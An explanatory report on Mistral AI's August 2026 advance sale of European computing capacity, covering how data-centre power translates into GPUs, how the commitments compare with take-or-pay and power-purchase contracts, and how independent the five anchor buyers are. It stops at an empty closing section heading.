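# Mistral's advance sale of European computing capacity, August 2026

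## What is Mistral, and why is computing capacity measured in watts?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops artificial intelligence models and, since 2025, has been setting up its own computing infrastructure to train and run them. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Mensch is chief executive, Lacroix chief technology officer and Lample chief scientist. On 11 August 2026 the company announced European Compute Units (ECUs), multi-year customer commitments that convert into access to data centres it has yet to build, alongside a plan for up to one gigawatt (GW) of capacity in Europe by 2030. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the industry uses both units to describe the size of data centres.

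### Models, customers and revenue

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, later in 2023. It was open-weight, meaning that Mistral published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone could download, run and modify it. In *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, a profile from the research firm Sacra, Asplund credits Mistral 7B as the first open-weight model to come close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading closed model, at a fraction of the running cost.

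Mistral lost that lead around the turn of 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 and R1, open models that were cheaper and more capable than their rivals. According to Asplund, Mistral then shifted from competing as an open-model laboratory to selling large companies private installations of its models, with tools and support. It has since caught up with the Chinese open models in coding. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 40% for GLM-5.3 from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai. The best closed models remain well ahead. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

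Mistral gives models away, so it charges for other work, such as adapting models to a client's own data and helping the client run them on its own machines. TIME (2026) noted that this appeals to companies and governments that want to keep sensitive data in-house. Mistral's first customer was the French bank BNP Paribas, in 2023, when Mistral had 15 employees. The bank now runs Mistral's models on its own premises, and its corporate and institutional division has extended its language-model platform to 65,000 users, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). Mistral also builds public services with the governments of France, Luxembourg, Singapore, Morocco, Greece and Slovakia.

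By September 2026 Mistral had more than 125 enterprise customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. This count is weak evidence of demand for Mistral's own data centres, because renting out computing capacity is a newer and separate business. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) acknowledges that a month earlier, most of the company's customers were running its models in their own data centres or cloud environments.

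The latest revenue figure is a forecast. Johan Bergqvist, the chief financial officer, told Reuters on 8 September 2026 that he expected Mistral's annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Annual recurring revenue is a rate at one moment, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue over the previous year is much lower. In February 2026, the company's reported run rate was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year before. Mensch gave that number to the Financial Times, and PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that it is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Asplund's outside estimate for January is also $400 million.

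In May, VentureBeat reported a more demanding target of €1 billion (about $1.17 billion) in revenue for all of 2026. If the run rate climbed evenly from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, Mistral would take in about $700 million over the year. Mistral could therefore meet the September forecast and still miss the May target by a wide margin.

### Why Mistral stopped relying on rented hardware

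AI models need GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once and come mostly from the American company Nvidia. Developers use them for training and inference. Training makes a model from data and occupies a large block of GPUs for weeks or months. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as people use the model, and the amount grows with the number of users.

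For most of its history, Mistral rented this capacity. The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) lists Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave as the suppliers. Microsoft and Google, like Amazon, are hyperscalers, the industry's word for very large cloud companies. CoreWeave is a smaller American firm that specialises in renting out GPUs.

Scarcity was one reason to change. When Mistral (2025) launched its own computing service, it described GPU hardware as "expensive and scarce" and said that securing critical workloads had been one of the difficulties in training its models. In May 2026, Lacroix told an audience in Paris that the supply of computing power was getting tighter and that Mistral was building data centres to secure capacity for itself and its customers. A developer that rents GPUs has to compete for them with the provider's other customers, and two of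 Mistral's providers also sell their own AI services.

Mistral also had a commercial reason to own its hardware. The Next Web noted in its report on the bank loan that many European companies and public bodies want AI services that do not run through American hyperscalers. Mistral could hardly offer that from rented space in Azure. Lacroix added that ownership gives Mistral early use of new hardware. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) also argues that the hardware for training and the hardware for inference are converging. If so, Mistral can buy racks to train a model and later earn money by using them to serve customers.

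These explanations come from a seller and leave out the cost of ownership. An owner has to pay for the building and the chips even if no one uses them, while a tenant can give up unneeded capacity when the lease ends. Mistral has still committed to owning its capacity. After its September 2026 funding round, Mensch told CNBC that the long-term plan was to "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", as quoted in ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

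The change took about a year. According to the timeline in Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, the company approved the project and started buying equipment in April 2025. On 11 June 2025 it announced the service as Mistral Compute, with ten launch partners including BNP Paribas, Orange and Thales. Customers would be able to rent anything from bare servers to a fully managed platform. The first racks, with Nvidia's GB200 chips, arrived in July 2025, and the newer GB300 followed in December. By February 2026 the GB200 machines were handling live work, and in March 2026 Mistral took on its first external customers. It had been selling capacity to outsiders for about five months when it asked companies to commit to ECUs for years ahead.

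### Why the industry counts in watts

A data centre supplies racks of computers with electricity and removes their heat. Engineers state the limits of its grid connection, transformers and cooling plant in watts, and this equipment typically outlasts several generations of chips. Floor area is a poor guide to capacity, because one rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts (kW). A GPU count is not much better, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Power is also often the hardest thing to get. A developer with money can order more chips, but grid connections in Europe are already scarce, as The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026) pointed out.

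The power limit matters more when a data centre is used for training. In an ordinary data centre, the computers are busy at different times, so their peaks in power use partly cancel out. GPUs training a model work in step, so according to Nvidia, the power draw of the whole cluster mirrors and amplifies the pattern of a single machine. The operator therefore needs enough power for all the GPUs to peak at once.

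Some of the electricity that enters a site never reaches the computers. Pumps, fans and chillers use part of it, and transformers lose a little more as heat. Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power drawn by the whole site ÷ power reaching the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.25, a site draws 1.25 MW from the grid for every megawatt that reaches the racks. A press release can call either figure "capacity". Mistral did not specify which one it meant by "up to 1 GW" in its August 2026 announcement.

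### How many GPUs run on one megawatt

Mistral's newer machines belong to Nvidia's GB300 family. A full rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors, according to Nvidia. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, gives its power as 118 kW for liquid-cooled equipment plus 18 kW for air-cooled equipment, or 136 kW in all. The whole rack is a better basis for the calculation than the GPUs alone, which draw at most about 1.4 kW each, or roughly 100 kW together. The other processors, network switches and power supplies use most of the rest.

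The conversion then has two steps:

- At the racks: 1,000 kW ÷ 136 kW = 7.4 racks, or about 530 GPUs per megawatt.
- For the whole site, with an allowance of 25% for cooling and losses: 1,000 kW ÷ 170 kW = 5.9 racks, or about 420 GPUs per megawatt.

The 25% allowance is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the climate and the cooling system. A 10% allowance would give about 480 GPUs, and a 40% allowance about 380. Power per rack also varies a little. The equipment maker Vertiv designed its cooling and power system for up to 142 kW per rack, according to ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025), which gives about 405 GPUs with the same 25% allowance. A round figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt of site power is precise enough for most purposes.

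Mistral's own hardware provides a check on this method. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that the company had trained Large 4 on a 10 MW cluster. Franzen reports 4,000 GPUs, which works out to 400 per megawatt. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* fits less well, because it gives 44 MW for 13,800 GB300 chips, or about 310 per megawatt. By the method above, those chips need roughly 33 MW. The other 11 MW may supply older chips or be held in reserve, or the 44 MW may cover more than this purchase.

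At 400 GPUs per megawatt, a gigawatt of site power would run about 400,000 current GPUs. If Mistral means a gigawatt at the racks, the number is closer to 530,000. Mistral does not state which it means, and the difference is more than 100,000 GPUs.

Neither number can be used to predict how much work the sites will do in 2030, because the chips will have changed by then. Nvidia advertises its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as producing up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 version. That is Nvidia's best case for its own product, but even a threefold gain would mean that a megawatt bought in 2028 does far more work than one bought in 2025. Watts measure the electricity a site can use, and the amount of computing a customer gets from that electricity depends on which chips the operator installs and when.

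### Operating, contracted and target capacity

A figure in megawatts can describe machines that are running, a promise from a customer or a plan. Mistral's figures as of August 2026 differ enormously between the three:

| Capacity | Meaning | Mistral, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | What runs today | About 40 MW (VentureBeat, May 2026) to 44 MW (The Next Web, August 2026) |
| Contracted | What customers have signed for | Undisclosed |
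| Target | What the company says it will build | About 200 MW by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030 |

The target for 2030 is more than twenty times the operating capacity. The Next Web noted that Mistral has published no capacity, price or delivery date for any ECU, so contracted capacity could be anywhere from a few megawatts to several hundred.

News coverage sometimes presents Mistral's plans as facts. When Mistral Compute launched in June 2025, The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* described it in the present tense, as a platform that runs on 18,000 Nvidia chips in a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris. Mistral received its first racks the following month, and in March 2026 it financed the purchase of 13,800 chips. Headlines in August 2026 made a similar mistake about a much larger amount of capacity, reporting that Mistral had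 already sold the gigawatt it hopes to build.

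## What did Mistral sell in August 2026?

Mistral sold several years of access to European computing capacity, most of which it has not yet built. It has not disclosed how much capacity it sold. The first buyers, which it calls its anchor group, are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consulting firm Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. The one gigawatt reported in headlines is the total capacity Mistral hopes to have built by 2030.

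### Why the gigawatt is not a sales figure

Some headlines in August 2026 said Mistral was pre-selling 1 GW, but The Next Web's article gave that figure only as the target for construction. Read charitably, the headlines mean that Mistral has started selling space in a one-gigawatt programme, which is accurate. Most readers will think customers have signed for the whole gigawatt, but it is very unlikely that they have.

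The 1 GW figure cannot be a count of ECUs sold, because Mistral was quoting it before it announced ECUs. A July 2026 news story carried by Euronext, about a separate agreement between Mistral and Microsoft, already gave 1 GW by 2030 as Mistral's target. Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, has reported the same target for 2029.

The numbers also make it implausible that the five buyers bought the whole gigawatt. Split evenly, it would give each of them 200 MW, or enough for about 80,000 current GPUs. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000, and a shipping group seems unlikely to need twenty times as many. The five would also have to share the gigawatt with Mistral, which needs capacity for its own models, and with Microsoft, which BTW Media describes as a buyer of capacity under the July agreement. Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, so buyers of the whole amount would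 probably have had to commit tens of billions.

Some of the confusion may come from Mistral's own pitch. According to *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* (2026), a digest of press coverage by the consultancy Renascence, Mistral said the commitments would "underwrite" 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by the end of 2030. Early orders can help underwrite a project without covering all of its output, just as a shopping centre's developer can borrow against a supermarket's lease and fill the other shops later. But the word is easy to misread, and Renascence also listed the 200 MW as "committed for delivery", which makes a construction plan sound like a contract. In the announcement, Mistral claimed only that the commitments "can support infrastructure in Europe" on a scale that no participant could secure alone.

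### What the commitments turn into

ECU buyers can use their capacity for any product on Mistral Compute and change the mix as their needs change. They can rent Nvidia GPUs for their own training and inference, while Mistral buys and maintains the hardware. Or they can use finished models, from Mistral or other developers, without dealing with GPUs, through Studio, Mistral's platform for building applications, and Vibe, its assistant. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, lists adapting models as another use. For example, a company could spend the first year of its commitment adapting a model to its own documents and the remaining years running it for its staff.

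Mistral has not published what one "unit" contains. It could be an amount of electrical power, a number of GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) or a sum of money. Over a long contract, the choice affects how much a buyer benefits from better chips. If chips become three times as fast during the term, a buyer that holds hours on a particular chip gains nothing. A buyer that holds a fixed number of megawatts gets more computing once Mistral installs the new chips, and a buyer that holds euros gains only if Mistral cuts its prices.

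Cloud companies typically charge for GPUs by the hour and for models by the token. GLM-5.2, the first outside model that Mistral is hosting, costs $1.40 per million input tokens, according to The Next Web. A buyer with 1,000 GPUs for five years has about 44 million GPU-hours. If it wants to exchange half of them for tokens in the third year, the contract needs a conversion rate, or at least a price list. Mistral has published neither for ECUs, so outsiders can't judge how valuable the option to switch is.

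The ECU is separate from the uptime guarantee that Mistral announced on the same day. That guarantee applies to the Priority Tier, an existing premium service for running models, and is set at 99.9%, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. A customer waiting for a data centre needs different protection, such as compensation if the site opens a year late, and Mistral has not announced any.

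### Does pooled demand decide what gets built?

Mistral also claims that companies that pool their long-term demand will influence which data centres are built, where they are built and who can use them. The claim about which ones are built is plausible. A company that needs 3 MW is too small to justify a 40 MW data centre, but ten such companies would fill three quarters of one. If they all commit before construction, the developer can start a building that none of them could have ordered alone.

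The claim about whom the capacity serves is true almost by definition, because Mistral cannot sell the same GPUs to someone else once a customer has booked them. When GPUs are scarce, this gives the buyers a real advantage and leaves less capacity for companies that did not sign.

The claim about location has less support. By August 2026 Mistral already had a site south of Paris and another under way in Sweden. According to The Next Web, it had also discussed a 1.4 GW campus in the Paris region with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia. Mistral has not announced that ECU buyers can choose or veto a site. A large customer can bargain over location in private, and Mistral would have good reason to listen, but big customers of any cloud company have that kind of influence.

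When Mistral (2026) announced a partnership with the Saudi AI company HUMAIN on 24 August, it described ECUs more modestly, as a structure for bringing together long-term commitments "so the capacity Europe needs gets built". This is easier to defend, since Mistral claims only that orders help construction go ahead.

### About five years, with no early exit

According to The Next Web, Lacroix, the chief technology officer, told European Business Magazine that partners commit for around five years and cannot leave early. In its announcement, Mistral mentioned only "multi-year" commitments.

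It is unclear when the five years begin. If they run from August 2026, they end in August 2031, and a buyer whose capacity opened at the end of 2030 would have about eight months to use it. If they run from delivery, a buyer whose capacity opened at the end of 2027 would have obligations until the end of 2032, more than six years after signing. Starting the term at delivery makes more commercial sense. A contract could also start on Mistral's existing machines and move to new sites later, but Mistral has not said which arrangement it uses.

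"No early exit" also doesn't establish how much a buyer owes. A company could promise to buy all its AI computing from Mistral for five years, with no right to cancel, and then need very little and pay Mistral hardly anything. No one has published a minimum payment, though the word "commitment" suggests that each buyer has agreed to a definite amount, and Mistral would find it hard to plan a data centre around anything vaguer.

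### Did the buyers pay in advance?

The five buyers have probably not paid in full, though the public evidence is indirect. The Next Web wrote that enterprises "commit money now", which could mean paying now or signing a contract to pay later. It also called the ECU a forward sale, in which the two sides agree terms today for later delivery and the buyer normally pays on delivery. Neither Mistral nor The Next Web has reported any payment by the five.

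The rest of Mistral's fundraising also suggests that ECU buyers promise to pay later. Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion by selling shares when it announced the ECUs, and The Next Web described the share sale as a source of equity but the ECUs as a source of "contracted demand". VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* compares ECUs to power-purchase agreements, under which a customer usually pays for electricity as the generator delivers it. Buyers could still pay a deposit, which would give Mistral some cash early and show that they were serious.

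Company accounts may eventually show whether customers paid up front or promised to pay later. If a customer pays up front, the seller records a liability until it provides the service. A promise to pay for future services generally stays off both balance sheets, although companies often disclose large purchase commitments in the notes. ASML, Amadeus and Capgemini are listed companies and publish annual accounts, but an ECU commitment may be too small for any of them to mention separately.

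### How an ECU compares with other contracts

In banking, an offtake contract is a long-term promise, made before or during construction, to buy what a facility will produce. ECUs fit that broad description, but offtake contracts and other ways of securing capacity in advance vary widely in what the buyer has to pay.

The terms matter a lot. In an invented example, a company wants 5 MW, roughly 2,000 GPUs, for five years at €40 million a year. The data centre opens a year late, and the company then finds it needs only 60% of the capacity.

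With a full prepayment, the company has paid €200 million before the first rack is running. It must wait through any delay, and if Mistral fails, the company has to try to recover its money as a creditor. Under a typical take-or-pay contract, it pays nothing during the delay, then €40 million every year, including €16 million for GPUs it leaves idle. With an option, it would pay a fee of perhaps €5 million for the right to buy at an agreed price. It could then decline, or order less if the terms allowed, and lose only the fee.

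A reservation is harder to define, because companies use the word for anything from a place in a queue to a binding contract. A power-purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator, such as a wind farm, often before it is built. In a common version, the buyer agrees to buy all the electricity the wind farm generates at a set price, so it pays nothing while construction is delayed. A buyer with more electricity than it needs can usually sell the surplus on the power market.

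| Contract | When the buyer pays | If the buyer needs less than it ordered | Fit with the known terms of an ECU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | Before delivery | It has already paid | Possible, but no one has reported a payment |
| Take-or-pay | Once capacity is available | It still pays the agreed minimum | Good, if ECUs carry a minimum payment |
| Reservation | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Mistral uses the word, which settles little |
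| Option | A fee now, the price only if it buys | It can decline to buy | Poor, because buyers cannot leave early |
| Power-purchase agreement | As the generator delivers | It pays, and can usually resell | Similar in timing and purpose; resale rights unknown |

The ban on early exit makes a pure option unlikely, because the buyer of an option can decline to use it. Mistral's sales material supports some form of reservation. In September 2026 Mistral was inviting customers to "reserve AI compute capacity in Europe" and promising them dedicated access. "Dedicated" normally means the provider sets hardware aside for one customer. However, Mistral did not mention ECUs there, so the invitation may also cover other contracts.

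ECUs resemble power-purchase agreements in that customers commit early and for years, and the developer can use those commitments to raise money. But electricity is a uniform product with a public market price, whereas computing loses value as better chips arrive, and an ECU buyer can choose among products that Mistral prices itself. Power-purchase agreements for new wind and solar farms also tend to run for ten years or more, about twice as long as an ECU.

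On the terms known so far, an ECU looks most like a take-or-pay contract with a free choice of products, but this inference depends on a minimum payment that Mistral has not confirmed. The Microsoft agreement is similarly unclear because Mensch declined to give specifics. BTW Media pointed out that without an exact value and term, outsiders cannot tell whether that "multibillion" deal is a purchase commitment, reserved capacity or something else. It added that a schedule would show when Mistral has to spend and when Microsoft has to consume. The same details are missing for ECUs.

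### What the buyers' chief executives said

Mistral published statements from the buyers' chief executives with its announcement. None of the statements includes an amount, a price or a date, and some discuss computing capacity more directly than others.

Luis Maroto of Amadeus came closest to describing an ECU. He said that capacity, control over deployment and continuity of operations are growing concerns for all companies, and that Mistral's project gives businesses the confidence to make "long-horizon commitments at scale". Christophe Fouquet of ASML described capacity as a task for Europe and praised Mistral for taking it on, but did not explain what ASML would run on the machines.

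Another statement describes the programme as a way of "giving our clients the compute, the partnerships" and the confidence they need. A consulting firm such as Capgemini could use ECUs to buy capacity in bulk and build services on it for its own customers. Those customers would use the capacity without signing with Mistral, and the firm would be taking a risk on their demand as well as its own.

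Rodolphe Saadé's statement for CMA CGM is mostly about using Mistral's models, which the shipping group was already paying for. Sifted reported on an earlier contract worth €100 million over five years. Under that contract, which is separate from the ECUs, Mistral sends a team to the group's headquarters in Marseille to find uses for AI and build models and agents. CMA CGM's new commitment has no published value, so it is impossible to tell how much it adds to the €100 million, or whether the group will mainly use its ECUs to run the models it had already ordered.

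TechCentral.ie also counted Factory, an American maker of coding agents, among the participants. This looks like a mistake, because Mistral quoted Factory's chief executive, Matan Grinberg, in the part of the announcement about hosting open models, and he did not mention a long-term commitment. No other company appears to have joined the anchor group since August.

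## Who are the five buyers, and how independent of Mistral are they?

At least four of the five anchor buyers already had direct or indirect ties to Mistral. ASML was its lead investor in 2025, and CMA CGM has also invested in it. Caisse des Dépôts owns part of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, which owns shares in Mistral and lends to it. Capgemini was already a customer. Amadeus seems to have had no business with Mistral before August 2026.

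### ASML

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Its sales reached €32.7 billion in 2025, helped by the boom in AI chips. In September 2025 it led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML (2025) put its contribution at €1.3 billion, about three quarters of the total.

That bought a minority holding, which ASML (2025) reported in its accounts for the year as 11.1% of Mistral on a fully diluted basis, counting shares that employees and others may receive later. École Polytechnique (2025), the engineering school where Mensch and Lample studied, called ASML the "main shareholder". ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also sits on Mistral's Strategic Committee in an advisory role.

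ASML's accounts also suggest that it does not think it has significant influence over Mistral. They class Mistral as an ordinary equity investment rather than an "associate", the accounting term for a company that an investor can influence significantly but does not control. ASML lists one associate, a Zeiss optics business in which it owns 24.9%.

ASML still has a lot of money at stake. It valued its Mistral stake at €1.74 billion at the end of 2025, including an unrealised gain of €416 million. In September 2026 it took part in Mistral's next round, which raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Mistral did not disclose each investor's new stake. If ASML had bought nothing, the new shares would have cut its stake from 11.1% to about 9.5%, worth roughly €2 billion, so its actual stake is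 probably a little larger.

ASML uses Mistral's models partly to write and check software. In the *Financial performance* chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, Dassen wrote that Mistral's language model supports coding and so "plays a pivotal role in the development of our systems". In May 2026, VentureBeat quoted an ASML speaker describing AI agents as "an always-on code reviewer" that catches defects before customers see them. ASML is also a partner, with Airbus and BMW, in the engineering product Mistral launched that month, which combines AI with physics models for design and simulation.

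These uses could justify a long commitment. Running agents that review code all day requires a steady supply of inference, and ASML has good reason to keep its source code and machine designs on hardware reserved for it. ASML may also need training capacity. Dassen said AI models could help lithography machines allow for effects such as temperature changes, where a thousandth of a degree can matter.

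### CMA CGM

CMA CGM, based in Marseille, is the world's third-largest shipping company, with more than 700 vessels and 170,000 employees, according to Stonepeak, an investment firm that is its partner in a ports business. CMA CGM also owns the logistics company CEVA and French news outlets, including the television channel BFM.

CMA CGM was one of Mistral's first investors. In a press release reprinted by The Maritime Executive as *CMA CGM Group New Custom-Designed AI Solutions from Mistral AI* (2025), the group said it invested in Mistral's first funding round, in June 2023. In 2025, Sifted also described it as an investor. Neither source gave the size of the stake. CMA CGM is not on the list of investors in the September 2026 round, so its percentage stake has probably shrunk, though it may have kept all its shares.

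The same press release announced the five-year, €100 million partnership, which should run until about April 2030. The planned work included automated claims processing, document management and a fact-checking system for journalists. A year later, Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) added cargo release and clients' requests for information to the list.

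Work of this kind recurs with every shipment, so the group can forecast it years ahead, but it may not need much computing. CMA CGM carried the equivalent of about 24 million twenty-foot containers in 2025. If a model read 100,000 tokens for each one, about the length of a novel, the reading would cost about $3.4 million a year at GLM-5.2's price of $1.40 per million input tokens. The model's answers would cost extra, but paperwork alone would use little of a large commitment. A large order would make more sense if the group expects agents to take over longer tasks or wants to train its own models.

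CMA CGM was an early investor in Mistral, but it also has other suppliers and works with Mistral's competitors. By April 2025 it had committed €500 million to AI, formed partnerships with Google and Perplexity, and invested in Poolside, another developer of AI models.

### Caisse des Dépôts

Caisse des Dépôts is a public financial institution that the French state founded in 1816. It manages regulated savings and public pension schemes, finances social housing and invests in French companies. It has its own balance sheet, separate from the government's budget, and answers to a supervisory board that includes members of parliament. The Next Web described its order as coming from "the state itself", which is close but not exact.

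Caisse des Dépôts is linked to Mistral through two banks, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale. Caisse des Dépôts and the French state each own just under half of Bpifrance. Caisse des Dépôts has also owned 66% of the postal group La Poste since 2020, and La Poste owns La Banque Postale. Both banks were among the seven that lent Mistral $830 million in March 2026, according to Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?*, a short summary of press coverage.

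Bpifrance is also a shareholder. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists it among the existing investors that joined the 2025 round, and it invested again in 2026. Bpifrance has also discussed the planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris with Mistral. Caisse des Dépôts therefore has an indirect interest in Mistral as an investment, a borrower and possibly a construction partner, in addition to its own order for capacity.

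French public institutions now have several reasons to want Mistral to succeed, and ordering computing capacity is one way to help. But the holdings don't prove that anyone coordinated the deals. Caisse des Dépôts shares control of Bpifrance with the state, and the banks may have judged the loan on its merits.

The statement from Olivier Sichel, chief executive of Caisse des Dépôts, fits that motive. In the Mistral announcement, he called innovating without relying on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe" but did not name anything the institution would run. Caisse des Dépôts could use AI on large numbers of confidential pension and savings records. However, it does not appear among the 42 customer stories in Mistral AI's *Bringing customers to the frontier*, so there is less evidence of an existing need than for ASML or CMA CGM.

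### Capgemini

Capgemini is a French consulting and IT services company. Mistral's customer page lists it as the user of a private software engineering assistant that helps its staff with client work. It could use ECU capacity to run that assistant for more of its programmers.

Capgemini is an integrator, a company that builds and installs systems from other companies' products. Mistral's customer page does not describe it as an integrator or as a reseller, which buys products to sell on, and a resale agreement for ECUs remains unconfirmed. If Capgemini does plan to resell the capacity, its order would be stronger evidence of demand with clients already signed up.

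Capgemini has no known shareholding in Mistral and is also backing another source of European capacity. EDF, the French electricity company, lists it as a member of the AION consortium, along with Orange, Scaleway and EDF itself, among others. The consortium is bidding to build a French site under the European Union's AI Gigafactories initiative. Capgemini seems to want European computing capacity from more than one supplier, so its order looks less like a favour to Mistral.

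### Amadeus

Amadeus, a Spanish company, runs much of the software behind travel bookings. Its systems handle search, pricing, ticketing and airport departures for airlines, hotels and travel agencies, according to the World Economic Forum. Airlines need these systems around the clock, which may explain why Amadeus's chief executive stressed continuity of operations in the August announcement.

Amadeus is adding AI to these products. *Turning AI potential into travel reality* (Plaza, 2026) describes Amadeus Max, an assistant for hotels, airlines and travel sellers, and Cytric Assistant, for business travellers and their companies' travel managers. If customers use these assistants heavily, Amadeus will need inference capacity for as long as it sells them.

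Maria Plaza, who heads Amadeus's AI office, published that review on 6 August 2026, five days before the ECU announcement. She named Google, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services, Accenture and Databricks as partners, but did not mention Mistral. Amadeus is also absent from Mistral's customer page and from the list of investors in the September round. Hospitality Net's *Amadeus and Google Sign Landmark Partnership to Propel Cloud-Based Operations* reported that Amadeus had agreed to move part of its platform to Google Cloud.

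The Amadeus order is the most informative of the five about outside demand, because the company could have bought more capacity from its existing American suppliers, Google and Microsoft, but chose to commit to Mistral as well. The order could be small, since a company that relies on those suppliers might sign for a few megawatts elsewhere as insurance.

### The ties side by side

All five are now customers because of their ECU commitments, so the customer column covers only earlier business.

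| Buyer | Customer before August 2026 | Shareholder | Lender or owner of a lender | Commercial partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Yes | Yes, 11.1% at the end of 2025 | None known | Yes, since September 2025 |
| CMA CGM | Yes | Yes, since June 2023; size undisclosed | None known | Yes, since April 2025 |
| Caisse des Dépôts | None known | Indirectly, through Bpifrance | Yes, through Bpifrance and La Banque Postale | Indirectly; Bpifrance has discussed a joint campus |
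| Capgemini | Yes | None known | None known | Possibly, as an integrator |
| Amadeus | None known | None known | None known | None known |

"None known" leaves open the possibility that Capgemini or Amadeus has a small holding, though there is no evidence of one. Mistral's announcements name the investors in each round, but these lists can omit existing shareholders, as the latest one omits CMA CGM.

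### Do orders from shareholders count as demand?

The Next Web argued that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand in the open market than an order from a buyer with no stake in the company. A shareholder can gain from an order even if it doesn't need all the capacity. Mistral announced the ECUs while negotiating its €3 billion funding round, when evidence of demand was especially useful.

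A rough calculation suggests that this incentive would be small for ASML. If ASML placed the invented 5 MW order from earlier, at €40 million a year, and Mistral kept a quarter of the price as profit, ASML's share of that profit, at about 10%, would be €1 million a year. That is far too little to justify the order by itself.

The effect on Mistral's valuation could matter more. ASML's stake is worth about €2 billion, so a 2% rise in the valuation would add €40 million, equal to a full year's payments in the example. But ASML would owe the payments in cash, while the gain would exist only on paper until it sold its shares. ASML is unlikely to have ordered capacity it had no use for, but its stake may have led it to order somewhat more, or sooner, than it otherwise would have.

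CMA CGM has the same kind of incentive, probably on a smaller scale. For Caisse des Dépôts, public policy may matter more than profit. Policy could also have influenced the private French buyers. President Emmanuel Macron directly encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral, according to The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe's best AI hope* (2025). There is no evidence that this affected any ECU order, but three of the five buyers are French, and French companies have more reason than German or Swedish ones to support a French national champion.

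On the other hand, ASML and CMA CGM know more about Mistral than most customers do. Dassen advises on its strategy, and CMA CGM arranged for a Mistral team to work at its headquarters. Both companies have had a chance to find out whether Mistral's models are useful and its engineers deliver. If they had been disappointed, they could have kept their shares without ordering years of capacity in advance. Their orders are therefore good evidence that Mistral can keep customers, but little evidence of how many new ones it can win.

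A binding payment, if the contracts contain one, is also worth as much from a shareholder as from any other customer. ASML ended 2025 with €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. A buyer's shareholding matters mainly if something goes wrong. An investor might accept late delivery to protect its stake, or agree to pay more to keep Mistral in business, whereas an ordinary customer would be quicker to demand compensation.

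So the five orders are better evidence that Mistral will have some paying customers than that Europe wants a gigawatt of its capacity. How much better depends on how much each company bought, which the announcement doesn't show. If ASML had taken 40 MW of a 50 MW total, most of the demand would come from one shareholder. The case for an open market would be much stronger if Amadeus and Capgemini had taken that 40 MW instead.

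### Which further buyers would strengthen the signal?

Many of Mistral's best-known customers have financial ties to it, so a longer list of buyers would not necessarily show more independent demand. BNP Paribas is a customer, shareholder and lender. HSBC, another customer, was also among the seven banks behind the loan. Microsoft has made a large commitment of its own. The July agreement gave it no new shares, but Euronews (2026) reported that it was already an investor in Mistral.

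Airbus would be a stronger addition. It signed a partnership with Mistral in May covering aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, including confidential military work (Airbus, 2026), and is not among the investors named in September. However, the French state owns about a tenth of Airbus, so its order could still reflect political support. BMW and Ericsson, both on Mistral's customer page, would be more independent because they are based outside France and have no known shareholding in Mistral.

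The best evidence would come from a company that does not use Mistral's models, such as another AI developer renting GPUs to train its own. Such a buyer could rent from any cloud provider, so it would choose Mistral only if the hardware's price, location or reliability was better. It would also need to disclose the size of its order, because a very small order would show little more than curiosity.

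## What has Mistral built, and what stands between it and one gigawatt?

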